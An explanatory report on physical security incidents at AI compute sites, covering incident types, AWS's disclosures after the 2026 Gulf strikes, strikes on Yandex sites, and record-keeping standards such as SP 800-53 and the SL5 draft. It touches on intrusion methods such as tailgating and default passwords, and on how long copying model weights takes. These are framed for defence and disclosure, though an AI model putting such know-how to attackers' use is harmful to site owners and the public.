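# Reporting physical security incidents at AI data centres

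## What is a physical security incident at an AI compute site, and who needs to know about it?

An AI compute site is a data centre, or a hall within one, that holds the chips on which companies train or run AI models. A physical security incident is an act against the site's premises, equipment or people that is known or suspected to be deliberate. Burglars, saboteurs, spies, armies and employees with valid badges can all cause one. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), and much of that money buys hardware small enough to carry away in a van.

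### The site and the companies in it

From the road, a compute site looks like a warehouse with an unusually large electricity supply. It holds rows of racks, which are steel cabinets full of servers, and each server contains several AI chips. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so cooling equipment takes up much of the remaining space, along with batteries and generators for power cuts. Ascierto and Traver (2021), in *Data center security*, sort a site's defences into four rings: the grounds, the building, the computer room, and the rack or cage. They wrote for the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centres. A cage is a wire enclosure around one customer's racks in a shared building, and some have a double mesh so that nobody can pass a thumb drive through. The grounds matter because the cooling towers, substations and network cables are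 there.

The operator runs the building, its power, its cooling and its guards. A tenant rents space or computing capacity in a building that someone else runs. The developer trains the AI model and owns its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The chips may belong to any of these companies, or to a separate one that leases them out. An electricity company usually owns the lines and the substation, though some sites now build their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The state controls the export of the best chips and is sometimes a customer. For example, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), the US military runs some of its work, including intelligence functions that use Anthropic's model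 Claude, on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

A large cloud company can fill most of these roles at once. Elsewhere, the roles are split among different organisations, and so is the knowledge needed to judge an incident. For example, a guard who finds a cage door open at night often works for a contractor. The operator knows which tenant rents the cage, and the tenant knows which servers are in it. But if the tenant resells its capacity, perhaps only the developer knows that a copy of its newest model was on those servers that evening. Ascierto and Traver's list of measures for protecting cages includes keeping customer and server names off equipment. This is a sensible precaution because it keeps intruders from knowing which rack is worth opening, but it also makes it harder for the guard to decide whom to wake.

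Erich Sanchack heads Salute, a contractor that serves 80% of data-centre operators and supplies guards to them. He told Bloomberg Government, "We build the road", and added that the firm does not control the traffic. This division of labour is reasonable for preventing break-ins but awkward for reporting them, because the contractor sees an incident first but is least able to say how serious it is.

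### Seven classes of incident

An intrusion occurs when someone is somewhere they don't have permission to be. The most common form is tailgating, in which a stranger follows an authorised person through a door before it closes. Almost every other kind of incident can look like a simple intrusion when first discovered.

Theft at a compute site means the theft of chips or drives. *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware* (Bild, 2026) reports that in 2025 California authorities investigated burglaries in Fremont and Union City of more than $7.5 million worth of hardware from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

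Tampering changes equipment but leaves it in place. The clearest recent example comes from an office. Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs* reports that the supervisor allegedly took processors, memory and hard drives out of Homeland Security computers and replaced them with inferior parts. Someone with the same access to an AI server could add a part as easily as remove one.

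Sabotage is meant to break or disable equipment. Prosecutors in Arizona allege that on 21 June 2026 a man entered a fenced substation in Mesa, which supplies a nearby data centre, and set off an explosion while trying to place a home-made bomb on the equipment. Rossmann (2026) reports in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* that the damage came to nearly $148,000 and that the trial is due in March 2027. Ascierto and Traver count a data centre's substations as part of its site, but this one belonged to the electricity company, Salt River Project, which was responsible for guarding the fence. The suspect, who had been burned in the explosion, made the emergency call.

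Insider acts overlap with the other classes because they are defined by who commits them, which can be any employee, supplier or visitor authorised to be inside. Such a person can power down servers, cut fibre or wipe storage without breaking in. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* describes a case at a company office, where the device was allegedly meant to record conversations about the firm's most advanced work. The same device in a data centre's control room would be an incident at a compute site.

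Surveillance covers watching and recording from outside, such as from a car that returns to the same gate every evening or a drone that films the cooling towers. Because no harm has happened yet, some rules provide for a suspicious activity report, which describes behaviour that may be preparation for an attack. Armed attack was mostly a subject for planning exercises until March 2026, when Iran struck AWS sites in the Gulf. Fortune described these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

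### Accidents, outages and hacking

Outage counts are a poor measure of break-ins. An outage is a loss of service from any cause, and most outages have nothing to do with security. For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators what had caused their most recent serious outage. Power problems accounted for 45% of the answers. Cooling, networks, fire and "information security" had their own categories, but physical attack did not. A break-in may also cause no outage, for example if a thief takes one drive from a cage.

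Accidents are harder to separate because the difference lies in intent. Engineers inside the site see the same loss of signal whether a digger, a copper thief or a saboteur cut the fibre cable outside the fence. Fibre and cable faults were the leading cause of publicly reported outages in 2025, and Donnellan and colleagues list all three explanations but could not determine what share of the faults each caused. The definition says "suspected deliberate" because a site that waits for proof of intent will report late or never.

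The definition also excludes accidental breaches of policy and casual disregard of the rules, such as a technician propping open a door or a visitor walking around without an escort. Ascierto and Traver note that many of what the industry calls physical security incidents are of this kind. They belong in the site's own records, but they are not attacks, and a total that combines them with burglaries is a poor measure of either.

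A purely digital breach involves nobody at the site and no damage to its equipment. Two kinds of incident are partly digital and partly physical. Someone can attack the building through its computers, since the cooling, fire-suppression and door systems all run on software. The security firm Phobos Group showed the Uptime Institute that a default password was enough to reach the controls of cooling units from a widely used supplier. A real attacker could have changed the temperature settings and the alarms. Thieves can also hijack shipments on the road by breaking into accounts and faking GPS signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.

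When hardware is stolen in transit, it is not obvious that any compute site has an incident to report. In the theft that gave Bild's article its title, six pallets of Nvidia hardware left Oakland on a truck with a food haulier's logo and never reached Fort Worth, but no compute site lost anything from its halls. Much of the known theft seems to be of this kind. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites expert estimates of more than $100 million in stolen components since June 2026.

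Sites also need to distinguish protests from security incidents. Police had arrested at least 37 people, most of them peaceful, at protests against data centres by early August 2026 (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). A crowd at the gate is not a security incident, but anyone who climbs the fence is an intruder, whatever their cause. If guards log every placard as suspicious activity, the entries that matter will be hard to find.

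### What an intruder can take or spoil

The theft of model weights can be hard to notice because the owner still has them after a thief copies them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Copying the files leaves nothing missing and may not set off an alarm. If a thief steals a properly encrypted drive instead, they gain little more than the hardware. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who reaches a running machine may be able to get them despite the encryption.

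Chips are a more familiar target for thieves. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, describes one transaction in which a dealer ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. US prosecutors say the dealer sent more than $300 million worth of such servers to China without a licence. The dealer bought those servers, but stolen ones can be smuggled the same way, so a burglary at a compute site may interest export-control officials as well as the insurer.

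The effects of an outage depend on what the site does. Users notice within minutes if the site answers their requests. At a site that trains models, a power or cooling failure can destroy expensive work without any customer noticing, as Donnellan and colleagues point out. Sabotage there could set a developer back by weeks and leave no public trace.

The easiest loss to overlook is trust in the hardware. Once a stranger has been alone with a server, its owner cannot tell by looking whether every part is still the original, and a server with a swapped part may still start normally and pass its tests. The owner has to choose between paying for an expensive inspection, scrapping a working machine, and continuing to use it without checking. The owner can make that choice only if someone reports that the stranger was there.

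### Who hears of it, and what they do

There are four kinds of reporting. A record is an entry that the site keeps for its own use and for later inspection, such as a door log or the serial numbers that guards write down as computers enter and leave. A notification is a quick first report to an authority or a customer. A follow-up report is a later, written account of causes and corrections. Disclosure means telling investors or the public. Each rule that requires one of these has a trigger, the fact that makes an event reportable.

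Press coverage of the Mesa explosion shows why a first report and a later one are both necessary. On the day of the explosion, *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* (Weiss, 2026) reported that officers doing a welfare check had found a person electrocuted inside a high-voltage facility. Five months later, *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* (Corrado, 2026) reported an indictment over an explosive device on a circuit breaker. An operator that waited to be sure of its facts would have notified others months late, and without a later correction, its first report would still describe the incident as "tampering".

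A report is of little use to the police unless it arrives within hours. Investigators followed the Oakland truck through several long stops in California before they lost it in San Bernardino County. They need times, pictures and serial numbers, and have little use for an analysis of causes. A regulator wants that analysis from many sites, so that it can spot patterns no single operator can see, such as the same drone flying over five data centres. Someone has to look for those patterns, and such work can be interrupted. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government reported that a government shutdown had halted work at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on how data-centre failures might spread to sectors such as healthcare.

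Customers act to limit their own losses. After the Gulf strikes, AWS advised customers with workloads in the region to move them elsewhere, TechTarget reported. A developer that hears of an intrusion can also change its encryption keys and take suspect servers out of use, but any delay gives the thief more time with the old keys. Investors reprice the risk or withhold money. Pure Data Centre Group, a London company that builds and runs data centres, paused its investment in Middle East projects after a missile or drone damaged one of its sites, according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026).

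The public can do the least about an incident in the short run but perhaps has the most at stake in the long run. It includes neighbours of the site, people whose bank or hospital depends on the machines, and voters who decide whether such sites need stricter rules. A detailed account of how someone got in is useful to these people but also to future burglars, and much of the argument over disclosure stems from this.

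### How thin the record was

For most of the industry's history, data centres had few physical security incidents to disclose, or few that anyone had recorded. Ascierto and Traver reported in March 2021 that the Uptime Institute had recorded no outages caused by sabotage in 27 years of collecting incident reports. They took this as a sign that security was working and warned operators against relaxing it.

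The finding covers only outages, so it excludes theft, spying and tampering that left the service running. It also relies on what members chose to share in confidence. The two authors acknowledged that unauthorised actions could have caused some of the many incidents their files attribute to human error. Still, a wave of successful sabotage would have been hard to miss over 27 years, and the finding is probably about right for the early cloud era. It has been out of date since March 2026, when the strikes in the Gulf forced AWS sites offline.

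Physical security incidents at AI compute sites are still poorly counted. Most operators in the Uptime Institute's *Data Center Security Survey 2025* (2025) had experienced a cyber incident that year, but there is no obvious equivalent figure for physical incidents. Donnellan and colleagues, writing two months after the strikes, rated the accuracy of public outage reports as "poor" and said that the incidence and causes of failures at AI training sites were not yet well understood. Their database of public outages includes only failures that end users noticed, so it would normally omit a break-in at a training site.

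## What did companies disclose after the physical attacks of 2026?

Iran's strikes on AWS sites in March 2026 are probably the best-documented physical attacks on data centres so far, because customers noticed at once and AWS already posted updates about outages on a public status page. AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power so that one can fail without taking down the rest. The region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three zones.

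### The first 52 hours

Two outage-tracking services kept timestamped copies of AWS's posts. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) covers the UAE, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) covers Bahrain. AWS put the first impact at about 12:30 UTC on 1 March, so its first notice came about 20 minutes after the strike. In a later post, AWS said the same zone lost power at about noon, half an hour before the reported impact. AWS did not publicly correct either time.

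| Time (UTC) | What AWS posted | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 12:51 | "Investigating issues" in the UAE | None given |
| 13:19 | A "localized power issue" in one UAE zone | None given |
| 14:09 | Servers and databases in that zone unavailable | "Multiple hours away" |
| 17:41 | "Objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire" | Several hours |
| 2 March, 05:56 | Errors in one Bahrain zone | None given |
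| 06:46 | A "localized power issue" in a second UAE zone | "Multiple hours away" |
| 07:09 | A "localized power issue" in Bahrain | None given |
| 14:22 | Buildings, cooling and power in the UAE need repair | At least a day |
| 3 March, 00:19 | Drones "directly struck" two UAE sites; another landed near a Bahrain site | "Prolonged" |
| 16:14 (UAE), 16:40 (Bahrain) | Further updates will go only to affected customers | None given |

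AWS reported the outage quickly but was slow to disclose the attack. Only one post mentioned "objects", and it also explained that the fire department had cut the power and that AWS was waiting for permission to restore it. AWS then went back to describing power faults, both in the second UAE zone and in Bahrain. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon would not confirm an Iranian attack and referred the publication to the status page. The Stack, a technology news site, also got no answers beyond the status page, and counted nearly 36 hours between the first notice and the post that mentioned drones.

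Uncertainty about the cause may explain part of the delay. By the Emirati military's count, Iran had attacked the country with 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones. A company still waiting for firefighters to hand back its building might not have known whether a missile, a drone or falling debris had hit it. This explanation is weaker for the second day. At 11:27 UTC on 2 March, the software company Kong told its customers about "significant physical infrastructure damage" in both countries (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026), almost 13 hours before AWS publicly named drones. Kong did not explain how it knew. AWS may have told some customers early, or Kong may have inferred it from the news.

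The delay mattered because customers can escape a power fault in one building by moving to another zone in the same region, but an air raid is a reason to move to another country. On 1 March AWS advised customers to use the other UAE zones or, if they could, another region. One of those zones failed within a day, cutting off anyone who had moved there. On the afternoon of 2 March, Kong was moving its services into Bahrain's two healthy zones. At 22:29 that evening, AWS first suggested that customers in Bahrain back up their data outside the region. The whole Bahrain region went offline the following month.

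### What the posts left out

AWS gave its fullest account in a post at 00:19 on 3 March. It listed structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fighting the fires, and gave the number of sites and the affected zones, but no addresses. AWS did not say whether anyone was hurt, only that it was prioritising the safety of its staff. It attributed the strikes to "the ongoing conflict in the Middle East" without naming Iran.

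AWS also did not say what equipment it lost. Its list of affected services included SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models, but AWS did not say whether the damaged halls held AI chips, or how many. It also did not say whether anyone had checked that every server and drive was still there. Firefighters and repair crews had been working in buildings without mains power, where door logs and cameras may not have been working. There is no sign that anyone took anything, but a developer with model weights on those machines would have wanted to know whether AWS had checked. If AWS told any developers, it did so privately.

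Companies had a reason to withhold details, because Iran was still attacking and a precise damage report would have helped it choose which buildings to hit again. That reason applies to addresses and the state of individual halls. It is much harder to justify withholding the number of injured staff, or the fact of an attack that the attacker already knew about, on the same grounds.

Businesses that depended on the sites were no more forthcoming. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank blamed its app's failure on a regional IT disruption and did not mention AWS. In *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, The National reported that several other large UAE banks had problems at the same time, but it could not establish whether the strikes had caused them.

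### After the public updates stopped

On 3 March AWS announced "a more targeted communication model", under which affected customers would get updates through a private dashboard. This is a reasonable way to serve customers, who mostly want to know about their own servers. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, took it as a sign that AWS did not want to say much about the issue.

The next disruption gave that reading some support. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status page kept by a networking company that uses AWS, records trouble in a second Bahrain zone from 13:07 UTC, apparently on 23 March. *Amazon Says AWS's Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed a disruption that day, but only after Reuters asked. A spokesperson blamed drone activity in the area and did not immediately say whether a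 drone had hit the site. AWS had not updated its status page by that night, and the latest entry was still the one from 3 March when the trade outlet w.media checked again on 24 March for *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). The outlet also cautioned that the disruption might be a continuation of the earlier one.

Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies the public status feed, shows only two posts for each region after 3 March, and neither of the Bahrain posts mentions 23 March. In its September post, AWS dated the loss of the second Bahrain zone to April. Perhaps the zone recovered for a few days in between. Someone reading only AWS's public posts would not notice the discrepancy.

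The public learned of the 1 April attack from Bahrain's government and the press rather than from Amazon. Bahrain's interior ministry announced that crews were putting out a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. It did not identify the company, the damage or any casualties, as Pattanaik (2026) noted in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. The *Financial Times* then identified the site as Amazon's, citing a person familiar with the matter. Amazon did not respond to requests for comment, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had aimed at data centres that support "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). Their statement is poor evidence of damage,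 but it was the only first-hand account of the attack's intent available to the public.

On 30 April AWS posted that repairs in its Bahrain and UAE cloud regions would take several months and that it had suspended billing there. It did not immediately tell Reuters whether drones had hit its sites directly, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war*.

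On 15 September, more than six months after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved. Some had heard similar news earlier from their own suppliers. Before 3 September, the database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that there was currently no way to recover data held only in Bahrain.

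On 3 March, AWS wrote that the third UAE zone "continues to operate normally", but its September posts listed that zone among those affected and still under recovery. AWS has not publicly explained what happened there in between. It also wrote that it had "notified the relevant authorities", without saying which authorities, when, or under what rule.

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed at the end of April, gives investors little information about the financial effect of the strikes because its accounts have no separate line for them. The losses may have been too small to need one. AWS alone earned $14.2 billion in operating income that quarter, up from $11.5 billion a year earlier (Amazon, 2026), and the whole company's property and equipment stood at $397 billion. US investor-disclosure rules depend largely on whether a loss would matter to shareholders, and three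 damaged buildings are a small part of a total that size. A smaller operator with the same damage might have had to disclose it in detail.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy publicly suggested the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, a claim that others soon disputed. Russians could tell that something had happened because they had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating.

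Yandex's own admissions are much harder to establish. The Council's analysis, by Connor Martin, cites press reports for the disruption but no statement by Yandex about the damage. Its information on what the buildings contained comes from the company's earlier publicity. Yandex had advertised its three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips, and had published their locations. Outsiders could therefore work out that the drones had hit sites with AI hardware that Russia would struggle to replace under export controls, but not how many chips had survived. Some racks can remain usable after a building loses its roof and power, and Martin writes only that the strikes will "likely" set Russian AI back.

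Images supplied some of what companies did not disclose. The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a charity that studies the environmental effects of war, published satellite images of damaged sites and photographs from social media in *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). One image, from a Telegram channel, shows smoke rising behind blocks of flats. Such images can establish that a site burned, and sometimes which part of it, but they show almost nothing about the servers inside and nothing about the data.

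Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The site was not yet running any services, so there was no outage for users to notice. Ground photographs, satellite images and the attacker's claims matter more in such cases, as they would after a strike on a half-built AI campus.

CEOBS cites a conservative estimate of 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. Given that number, the Amazon posts are unusually detailed and a poor guide to what a typical owner discloses.

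### Cases outside war

In peacetime, incidents often become public through police action rather than visible damage. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The case became public only through the arrest, because nothing had stopped working and no customer could have noticed. TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested* that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A prosecution can reveal details that a company would rarely volunteer, such as the device's $14 price, which Tom's Hardware reported. But it reveals the facts that matter to the charge, which may not include what a rival could have learned from the recordings.

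The California burglaries and the Mesa substation explosion also became public through the authorities. An attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 18 October 2026 reached the press within days, along with claims that Russia had commissioned it. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. If so, the data centre was attacked because of one customer's equipment, and the public learned about the attack and the equipment at the same time.

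Pure Data Centre Group had a commercial reason to discuss the damage to its Gulf site, because it was explaining why it had stopped spending there.

### Why the quiet cases are missing

In almost all of these cases, the owner could not easily hide what had already happened: a fire, a service outage, a boast by the attackers or an arrest. It could decide only how much to add. AWS gave detailed information about which services were down and where customers should go, because customers needed it to act, but said much less about people, equipment and cause.

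Amazon confirmed the disruption of 23 March when a reporter asked, but left it off the public page. This is the most revealing case because AWS was under less pressure to disclose it. The region's problems were already public, the company had moved its updates to a private channel, and a second failure could be mistaken for a continuation of the first. One company's conduct during a war is too little to generalise from, but it suggests that even a visible incident can be left out of the public record once the initial alarm has passed.

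An incident with no visible effect is even less likely to enter the public record. AWS's status page tracks whether services work, so copied model weights or a swapped server part would not normally appear on it. The police can make such a case public only if somebody notices it and calls them. The public record therefore cannot show whether operators found intruders in their server halls in 2026 and told nobody.

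## What records must a site keep?

Most of what an operator can tell the police, a customer or a regulator about an incident comes from its own records. If somebody opens a cage at night and closes it again, those records may be the only way to find out later whether anything left the building.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists most of the useful records in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. NIST calls each rule a control and gives it a code, such as PE-3 for physical access. Many private compute sites have no legal duty to follow these controls, but they are a good guide to what an incident file should hold.

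### The incident file

The file starts with when the incident happened and when someone discovered it. Together with the time the intruder left, these times help establish what the intruder could have done. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second would need about 33 minutes to copy a two-terabyte model, so someone who spent four minutes in the room could have copied at most 12% of it that way. They could still have removed a drive or plugged in a device that went on copying after they left. The calculation is also unreliable if the clocks on doors, cameras and servers aren't synchronised, as each may keep its own time. AWS's two times for the first UAE strike were half an hour apart, and an error that large could change whether a theft appears possible.

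Door logs narrow down who was there, although they record the badge used, not the person holding it. NIST's examples of suspicious access are entries outside working hours, repeated visits to areas a person doesn't normally use, unusually long stays, and entries out of sequence. An out-of-sequence entry can reveal tailgating. If a badge opens the computer room without having opened the front door, its holder probably followed someone in.

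Visitor records need more detail. Open Security Architecture, a website that matches security standards to one another, lists the visitor's name, organisation, signature and identification, arrival and departure times, purpose of visit and host. The departure time is easy to forget, but without it the site can't tell whether the visitor was still inside when a drive went missing.

Video can show whether the person matched the badge and whether they carried anything out. Its main weakness is that recorders may overwrite the footage before anyone discovers a swapped server part, which may not happen until the next repair. Spacecraft makers face the same problem, since tampering may surface only after launch. SPARTA's *PE-6(4)*, part of a guide to protecting space systems, therefore recommends keeping footage of the vehicle for the whole mission. It also recommends stopping tests and carrying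 out an inspection if a door opens without a matching work order. A compute site could adopt the work-order rule cheaply if its technicians already work from repair tickets. Keeping years of footage is more expensive, and perhaps worth it only for racks that hold model weights.

Guards should write down what the cameras miss, such as a broken seal, a van's number plate, or what a stranger said when challenged. They should do this on the same shift, before anyone has settled on an explanation. If guards normally search bags at the exit, they should also record whether they searched any on that shift.

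Investigators need serial numbers to determine whether chips were taken, because a thief can replace an original part with an inferior one without changing the server count. The site has to compare what is in the racks with an inventory made before the incident, and then with its maintenance records to distinguish repairs from thefts. NIST suggests that those records name the workers and their escort, and list every component removed or replaced.

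For drives, the site also needs to record what was on them, whether they were encrypted, and where the key was. SP 800-53 also has an optional control for documenting how the site wiped a drive, who did it and who checked. If a missing drive appears in that record, the owner has probably lost hardware but no data. If the drive was encrypted and the thief has no copy of the key, the owner can destroy the key, and the site should record when that happened.

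These records cannot rule out that someone copied weights from a running server. Ruling that out requires computer logs showing which model was on the server, whether anyone restarted it or attached a device, and how much data moved. The logs must also cover traffic inside the building. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that training clusters move very large amounts of data between their own machines, while older defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving. A log kept only at the building's outer connection would not record a copy sent from one server to a drive plugged into another. In a rented hall, these logs usually belong to the tenant, so neither the tenant nor the landlord can complete the file alone.

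The file also needs a custody record for each piece of evidence, showing who collected it, where they stored it and who handled it next. Preserving evidence can conflict with getting the site running again. Restarting a suspect server clears its working memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder, so the file should say who ordered the restart and when.

The site records the cause and the correction last, often weeks later. "Door repaired" is a poor final entry because the next shift can't tell from it whether the lock failed or a colleague had propped the door open.

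### Which controls ask for these records

SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, together cover nearly everything in the file. The ISO codes below are from the 2022 edition.

| Record | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Door logs | PE-3 | A.7.2 |
| Visitor records | PE-8 | A.7.2 |
| Alarms, cameras and log reviews | PE-6 | A.7.4 |
| Inventory, and equipment entering or leaving | CM-8, PE-16 | A.5.9 |
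| Storage, transport and wiping of drives | MP-4, MP-5, MP-6 | A.7.10, A.7.14 |
| Repairs and replaced parts | MA-2 | A.7.13 |
| Incident records and internal reports | IR-5, IR-6 | A.5.24 to A.5.26, A.6.8 |
| Evidence, cause and correction | IR-4 | A.5.27, A.5.28 |

NIST's list is less strict than it looks because it lets each organisation set some of the requirements. PE-8, as The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW PE-8* reproduces it, requires a site to keep visitor records for an "organization-defined time period" and to review them at a frequency the organisation chooses. The organisation also decides how often to review door logs and how long to keep video. TAMU-CC's *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access*, a Texas university's policy, requires a review of door logs every three months and whenever something suspicious happens. That may suit a campus, but at a compute site, a thief's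 use of a badge could go unreviewed for nearly three months.

IR-6, the incident-reporting control, has the same gap. Staff must report suspected incidents to the organisation's own response team within a set period, and the organisation must then inform named authorities. The site chooses the period and the authorities unless a law or contract specifies them.

Some of the most useful NIST controls are optional. PE-3(2) covers checks for equipment leaving the site, PE-3(5) covers tamper seals, and PE-6(3) covers recording and keeping video. None of these is in NIST's standard baselines, the ready-made sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact, so a site can meet even the high baseline without searching bags. ISO/IEC 27001 is looser still. It calls for procedures to assess incidents, respond to them and collect evidence, but sets no retention period for footage.

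SOC 2 is a type of audit report in which an accountant examines whether a company's controls meet criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company largely chooses the controls. Open Security Architecture matches PE-3 to criterion CC6.4, which covers physical access. Criteria CC7.3 and CC7.4 cover evaluating security events and responding to them. SOC 2 creates a recording duty indirectly, because a company that tells its auditor it keeps visitor logs will have to produce some.

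### Who has to follow them

US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53 by law, and some states have similar rules for their own institutions. For example, Tarleton State University's *PE-6* gives the date by which Texas required the control and refers signs of a physical incident for reporting under IR-6.

Private companies mostly become subject to the catalogue through government contracts. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it applies to contractors through federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. A related rule requires defence contractors to log who enters their premises, and Truyo's *PE.L1-3.10.4* says they can meet it with a written list. A large cloud company will usually have some halls under these rules, but an approval covers a defined system, which may not include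 a training cluster for a private customer.

A developer that trains models in its own building and sells nothing to the government has no duty under SP 800-53. No general US law requires it to obtain an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report, although its customers, lenders or insurers may insist on one. A US nuclear plant, by contrast, must keep records of even lesser security events for its regulator to inspect.

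### Rules written for AI sites

The most demanding rules for AI sites come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for sites that need protection from the most capable states. It is meant to protect against an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft builds on SP 800-53 and fills in some of its blanks.

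Every machine with network access to the protected weights would sit in a "Red Zone", a sealed room built to the US intelligence agencies' standards for handling secrets. The room would have sensors on every entrance and motion detectors inside. Guards would have to answer an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. The five-minute limit presumably applies to a running AI server. At one gigabyte per second, five minutes is long enough to copy about 15% of a two-terabyte model. This is one reason the draft also requires hardware that keeps weights encrypted outside the chip.

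The draft's largest additions are to the records kept about people. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and one of them must escort anyone without that clearance and log everything that person does. This log is much better evidence than a door log, which might show only that a technician was inside for 40 minutes. The draft also limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, and requires larger transfers to go out on encrypted drives. Drives full of weights might then leave the building routinely, and the site would need the custody record to tell a delivery from a theft.

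The draft has no chapter on incident response or audit logs. This omission matters less because Thiergart and colleagues limited this version to measures that take years to prepare, and they expect most controls from existing high-security standards to apply as well. A bigger weakness is that the company's own security chief or site security manager would accredit the Red Zone. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it is voluntary and their involvement does not commit either company to follow it.

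NIST's work on AI sites has so far concentrated on the computers. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) analyses threats to computing, storage, access and management. It leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a "correlative initiative". The draft is voluntary for private companies, and comments closed on 25 September.

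That initiative does not seem to have published anything by early December 2026. The closest thing to a public record of it is the agenda NIST (2026) issued for a workshop on 22 and 23 July, days before the draft came out. Tomlinson was due to present an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" and to chair a session on construction and physical security. The framework may be the same initiative under another name, but the title of a talk is weak evidence for that.

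Industry is at a similar stage. The Security Industry Association (2026) published principles for data centres in July and described them as the basis for upcoming work on physical-security practices. In June the American Security Project, a think tank, was still asking the US government to establish physical-security baselines for AI data centres (*Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

### What an auditor's certificate tells a customer

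An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that an auditor found a working system for managing security within a stated scope. It doesn't list incidents, and a site that handled a burglary well can keep its certificate. The scope may cover a head office but not the hall where a customer's servers are.

A SOC 2 report is more informative. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six to 12 months, and lists the tests that failed. In the description of its system, the company must also disclose incidents that resulted from failed controls or caused a serious breach of its commitments to customers. A customer can learn of a past break-in from a Type 2 report if it happened within the period and the company noticed it and judged it serious enough to disclose.

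Auditors work from samples. If one checks 40 of 10,000 visitor entries at random, the chance of picking the single entry that records a spy's visit is 0.4%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to test whether reception staff fill in the log, but a very poor way to find a spy. A clean report is even weaker evidence if a tenant issued it, because the tenant can exclude controls run by the data centre's operator. The customer would then need the operator's report as well.

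The operator normally keeps the incident file, and a customer's right to see any of it depends largely on the contract. In a client alert for the law firm WilmerHale, Davidson, Geltzer and colleagues (2026) advise companies planning data centres to allocate security obligations by contract. An AI developer renting a hall could use the contract negotiations to ask for a list of past intrusions at the building and for access to the file on any future intrusion that reaches its racks. The developer will have much less leverage once its servers are installed.

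## What must a data-centre operator in the United States report?

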